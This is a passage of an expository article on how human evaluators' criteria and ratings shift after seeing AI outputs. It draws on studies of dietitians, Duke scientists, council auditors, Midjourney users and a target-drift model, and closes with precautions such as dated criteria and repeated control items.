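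People's criteria became more alike, which is better evidence for narrowing. Ten lay people and five language models did the same exercise, and after reading the answers, all the groups began to write criteria about features those answers contained. After reading an answer that began by telling the user that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added that an answer should say this right away. The models' new criteria mostly described what was already in the answers, much as models can repeat a physician's diagnosis.

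Narrowing would make lists more alike, but learning would too if everyone recognised the same good idea. The study can't separate the two effects because all the participants read the same three answers to each request. Separating them would have required a second group of experts who read different answers.

The experts objected to some of what they saw. One dietitian added a criterion that answers should not use the term "glycemic index", while a language model added one that rewarded explaining it. A maths teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a model's criterion called for the next steps as well. When experts react against an answer, it still determines what they think about, but they are also using knowledge that it didn't supply.

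Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any output and, if the budget allows, return later to look for errors and omissions. A user of EvalGen instead advised looking at 20 examples first. The two recommendations are compatible if people keep their early list when they start grading. The list records what they considered important before the model influenced them, and they can then add problems they hadn't foreseen as they find them in the examples.

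### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

A change in ratings over time can look like an improvement in the model. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested for this by having 63 scientists at Duke University rate research ideas in their own fields twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, they rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea from 0 to 10. The human-written idea, based on a recent paper, was the control. It was the same both times, and the scientists did not know they would see it again.

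After the first round, Zhang and colleagues tuned the system that selected the AI ideas to match the scientists' ratings. It then chose six ideas for each scientist from the same pool of 100 as before. The AI ideas in the second round scored 0.29 points higher on average, which would normally count as a success for the tuning. But the control idea rose by 0.44 points, and nobody had changed it. If that rise means the scientists had become more generous, it has to come off the gain for the AI ideas:

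Adjusted gain = 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15

Without rounding, the figure is −0.156, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so it is indistinguishable from zero.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tuning produced only a transient gain, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The confidence interval includes a true improvement of 0.45 points, which is more than the unadjusted gain. The rise in the control idea could also be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01. The study therefore leaves open whether the tuning achieved anything.

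The scientists also rated some AI ideas twice, because an average of 2.78 of the six were the same in both rounds. The new ideas scored 0.57 points higher than the ones they replaced. They made up about 54% of the second set, so they contributed about 0.54 × 0.57 = 0.31 points, slightly more than the total rise of 0.29. The ratings of the repeated ideas therefore seem not to have risen, which is hard to reconcile with a general increase in generosity. This estimate is rough because the number of repeats varied between scientists. The tuned system may also have favoured ideas that the scientists overrated the first time, and the ratings of those ideas would tend to fall when rated again.

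Even if the control idea's rating really rose, the passage of time may not be the cause. Scientists might find a human-written idea more impressive after reading a dozen AI ideas. Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule this out, and the number of days between the rounds did not predict the change. A group that rated the control idea twice without seeing any AI ideas would help to settle the question.

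The firmer result is that individual ratings varied considerably. A scientist's two ratings of the control idea agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. A single scientist's rating had to change by about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale to clearly exceed the noise.

However, the scientists did not clearly change how much weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity when they rated an idea overall. They seem to have looked for much the same things but given inconsistent scores, whereas EvalGen's users changed what they were looking for.

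### Auditors who found two risks in one rating

The best evidence for learning comes from auditors who found a problem in their own criteria. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with an audit office that identifies local councils at risk of financial distress. The researchers had data on 128 councils and built a prediction model from the auditors' past assessments.

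The first version of the model exposed inconsistencies in how the auditors had applied their criteria across councils and years. When the auditors reviewed these, they realised that their assessments had combined the risk that a council would soon run short of cash with the risk that it could not sustain its finances in the long run.

Suppose one council has large reserves but loses money every year, while another balances its budget but has little cash this month. An auditor thinking about the long run would worry about the first, and one thinking about cash would worry about the second. If both record their concern as "financial distress", a model trained on their assessments gets contradictory examples.

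After the auditors revised their criteria and supplied more data, the second version of the model matched their judgement more closely. That alone doesn't show that the criteria had improved, because the match would also have become closer if the auditors had shifted their judgement towards the model's. In the same way, GPT-4's labels scored higher when coders had seen its suggestions.

The distinction between continuing losses and low cash is better evidence, because it makes sense to someone who has never seen the model, and an earlier assessment had already listed the two as separate concerns. The model seems to have helped the auditors apply a distinction they partly knew. A further test would be whether the revised assessments predict which councils later run short of cash and which can't sustain their services.

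### Image prompts that drift towards the model

People who use image generators also adjust to what they see, but some of their changes make sense only for a particular model. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) studied prompts that people typed into the image generator Midjourney in early 2023, in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*. A user describes a picture, sees four versions and can reword the description to try again. The researchers sorted about 170,000 prompts into 107,051 threads, each an attempt to create one image. Midjourney did not learn from the user during a thread, so only the user could adapt.

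Over ten rounds, the prompts became longer and their sentences more complex, which suggests that people were adding details they had left out. A growing share of the words were "magic words" such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which describe little of the scene but are believed by many users to improve the picture. The prompts also became easier for GPT-2, an early language model, to predict, although longer texts tend to be more predictable anyway.

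Users requested a larger version of an image, a rough sign that they liked it, after 25% of prompts. Those prompts were longer than the rest, averaging 16.7 words compared with 14.8, and had a higher share of magic words, so users had some reason to adapt.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that people were both filling in details and adopting language that suited the model, but don't estimate how much each contributed. The effects were small. Only 645 threads, or 0.6%, reached ten rounds, so the trends describe unusually persistent users.

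People can also change their wording without changing their standards. Someone who adds "8K" to a prompt may want exactly the same picture as before. The auditors could defend their distinction on financial grounds, whereas the only reason to add "8K" is that the model seems to respond well to it.

Training a new model on the prompts that led to popular images could cause problems, because users wrote those prompts partly to suit the old model. Developers would be treating them as examples of how people naturally describe what they want, and the new model could then favour the same language even more strongly.

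### A target that changes from round to round

Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, offer a formal account of what happens when people revise their aims as they work with an AI. They call whatever counts as success at round t the target, Gₜ. In ordinary optimization, the target stays at its starting value, G₀, and each new output is an attempt to get closer to it. In their model, the target can change as well:

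Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ)

Hₜ is the history so far, including earlier targets and outputs, what the person and the AI did, and the person's reactions. Φ is whatever process turns that history into the next target.

The interaction can reveal a target by helping the person express an aim they already had, refine one by making a vague aim more specific, or "constitute" one by creating or replacing the standard of success. In the paper's example, a user asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at several and realises they want a warm, quiet neighbourhood café instead.

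This makes it harder to say whether a later result is better. Suppose the user's first and last images would get these scores out of ten:

| Image | Judged as a modern coffee shop | Judged as a neighbourhood café |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 3 |
| Last | 4 | 9 |

A user's target can change while they refine an image. If they rate each version as it appears, they might give the first an 8 and the last a 9, an apparent gain of one point. Yet the last image could be four points worse than the first by the original target and six points better by the new one. Anyone who says the image improved therefore needs to say which target they are using, and if the target has changed, someone also has to judge whether the change was a good one.

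Fourati and colleagues distinguish satisfaction with the output from endorsement of the target. For example, someone can be happy with a picture of a coffee shop and still decide that they no longer want a coffee shop. In their account, the process has converged only when the target has more or less stopped changing and the person endorses both the target and the way the output fulfils it.

Requiring people to endorse their changed standards is sensible but not sufficient, because the AI may have influenced the endorsement too. Fourati and colleagues warn that people may adopt an AI's suggestions and later regard them as their own preferences. They call it "target collapse" when people's aims narrow too early to the few options a system makes prominent, so that different people end up wanting similar things.

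One proposed test for path dependence is to give people with similar aims different sequences of suggestions and compare the targets they end up with. Different final targets would suggest that the interaction had shaped them, although ordinary changes of mind can look similar. The equation can't distinguish these explanations, because it puts no restrictions on Φ and so fits learning, narrowing and random shifts equally well. It is more useful as a reminder to record the target along with the output.

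Fourati and colleagues also argue that some tasks will need human participation however capable AI becomes. One objection is that a good enough AI could predict that the user will end up wanting the café and produce it straight away. They reply that a user who hasn't seen the alternatives might reject it. If the AI could persuade the user with an explanation, they argue, that explanation would help to form the target. This reply makes their claim hard to disprove, because any successful persuasion counts as participation.

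### Dated criteria, regrading and repeated items

The simplest precaution is to write down and date the criteria before seeing any output. Someone who later adds or loosens a criterion can note the date, the reason and the output that led to the change, then score the early and late outputs by both versions of the criteria. In the proper nouns example, this would show that the rise from 60% to 85% came from the change in the criterion.

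The notes also help to show whether people have learned something or have only narrowed their standards to fit one answer. A dietitian who rules out a diet because it is harmful has a reason that applies to any answer. A criterion that only describes the layout of one well-presented answer is worth rechecking, preferably against outputs from another model.

People can also regrade some of their early items. It is best to mix these with new ones and hide the original grades, or some people will repeat a grade just to be consistent, as one EvalGen user did. If the new grades are consistently more lenient, the early and late results aren't comparable until the person regrades more of the early items by the current standard.

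Software can make it easier to keep testing against old cases. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool for people who write the instructions behind an AI application, such as a bank's chatbot. Suppose the chatbot refuses to answer a question about credit scores because the customer also mentions a job application. The tool's user marks the refusal as wrong and records why, and the tool generates three similar questions to test whether the reason holds more broadly. These cases go into a test set. Whenever the user changes the instructions, the tool saves the new version, runs it on every case and shows the old and new responses side by side.

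Testing against the user's earlier labels would show when a change fixes one answer but spoils another. It does not by itself show that the user's standards have changed, because the old labels stay in the test set. A language model also gives the new responses an initial grade, using the earlier labels as examples. If the user has since become more lenient, the model may keep applying the stricter standard until the user corrects the old labels.

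Repeated control items, like the human-written idea in the Duke study, can show whether ratings are shifting in general. One item is of very little use for judging an individual, since a scientist's rating had to move by 4.4 points to stand out from the noise. If the errors on different items are independent, the threshold for the average change shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so with 20 items a change of about one point would be enough.

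Repeating twenty items takes time, however, and people may remember how they rated them. Zhang and colleagues repeated only one because their survey already took 20 to 30 minutes and they didn't want to tire the scientists. Experts who review outputs every week could spread the repeats over several sessions, with enough time in between to forget their earlier ratings.
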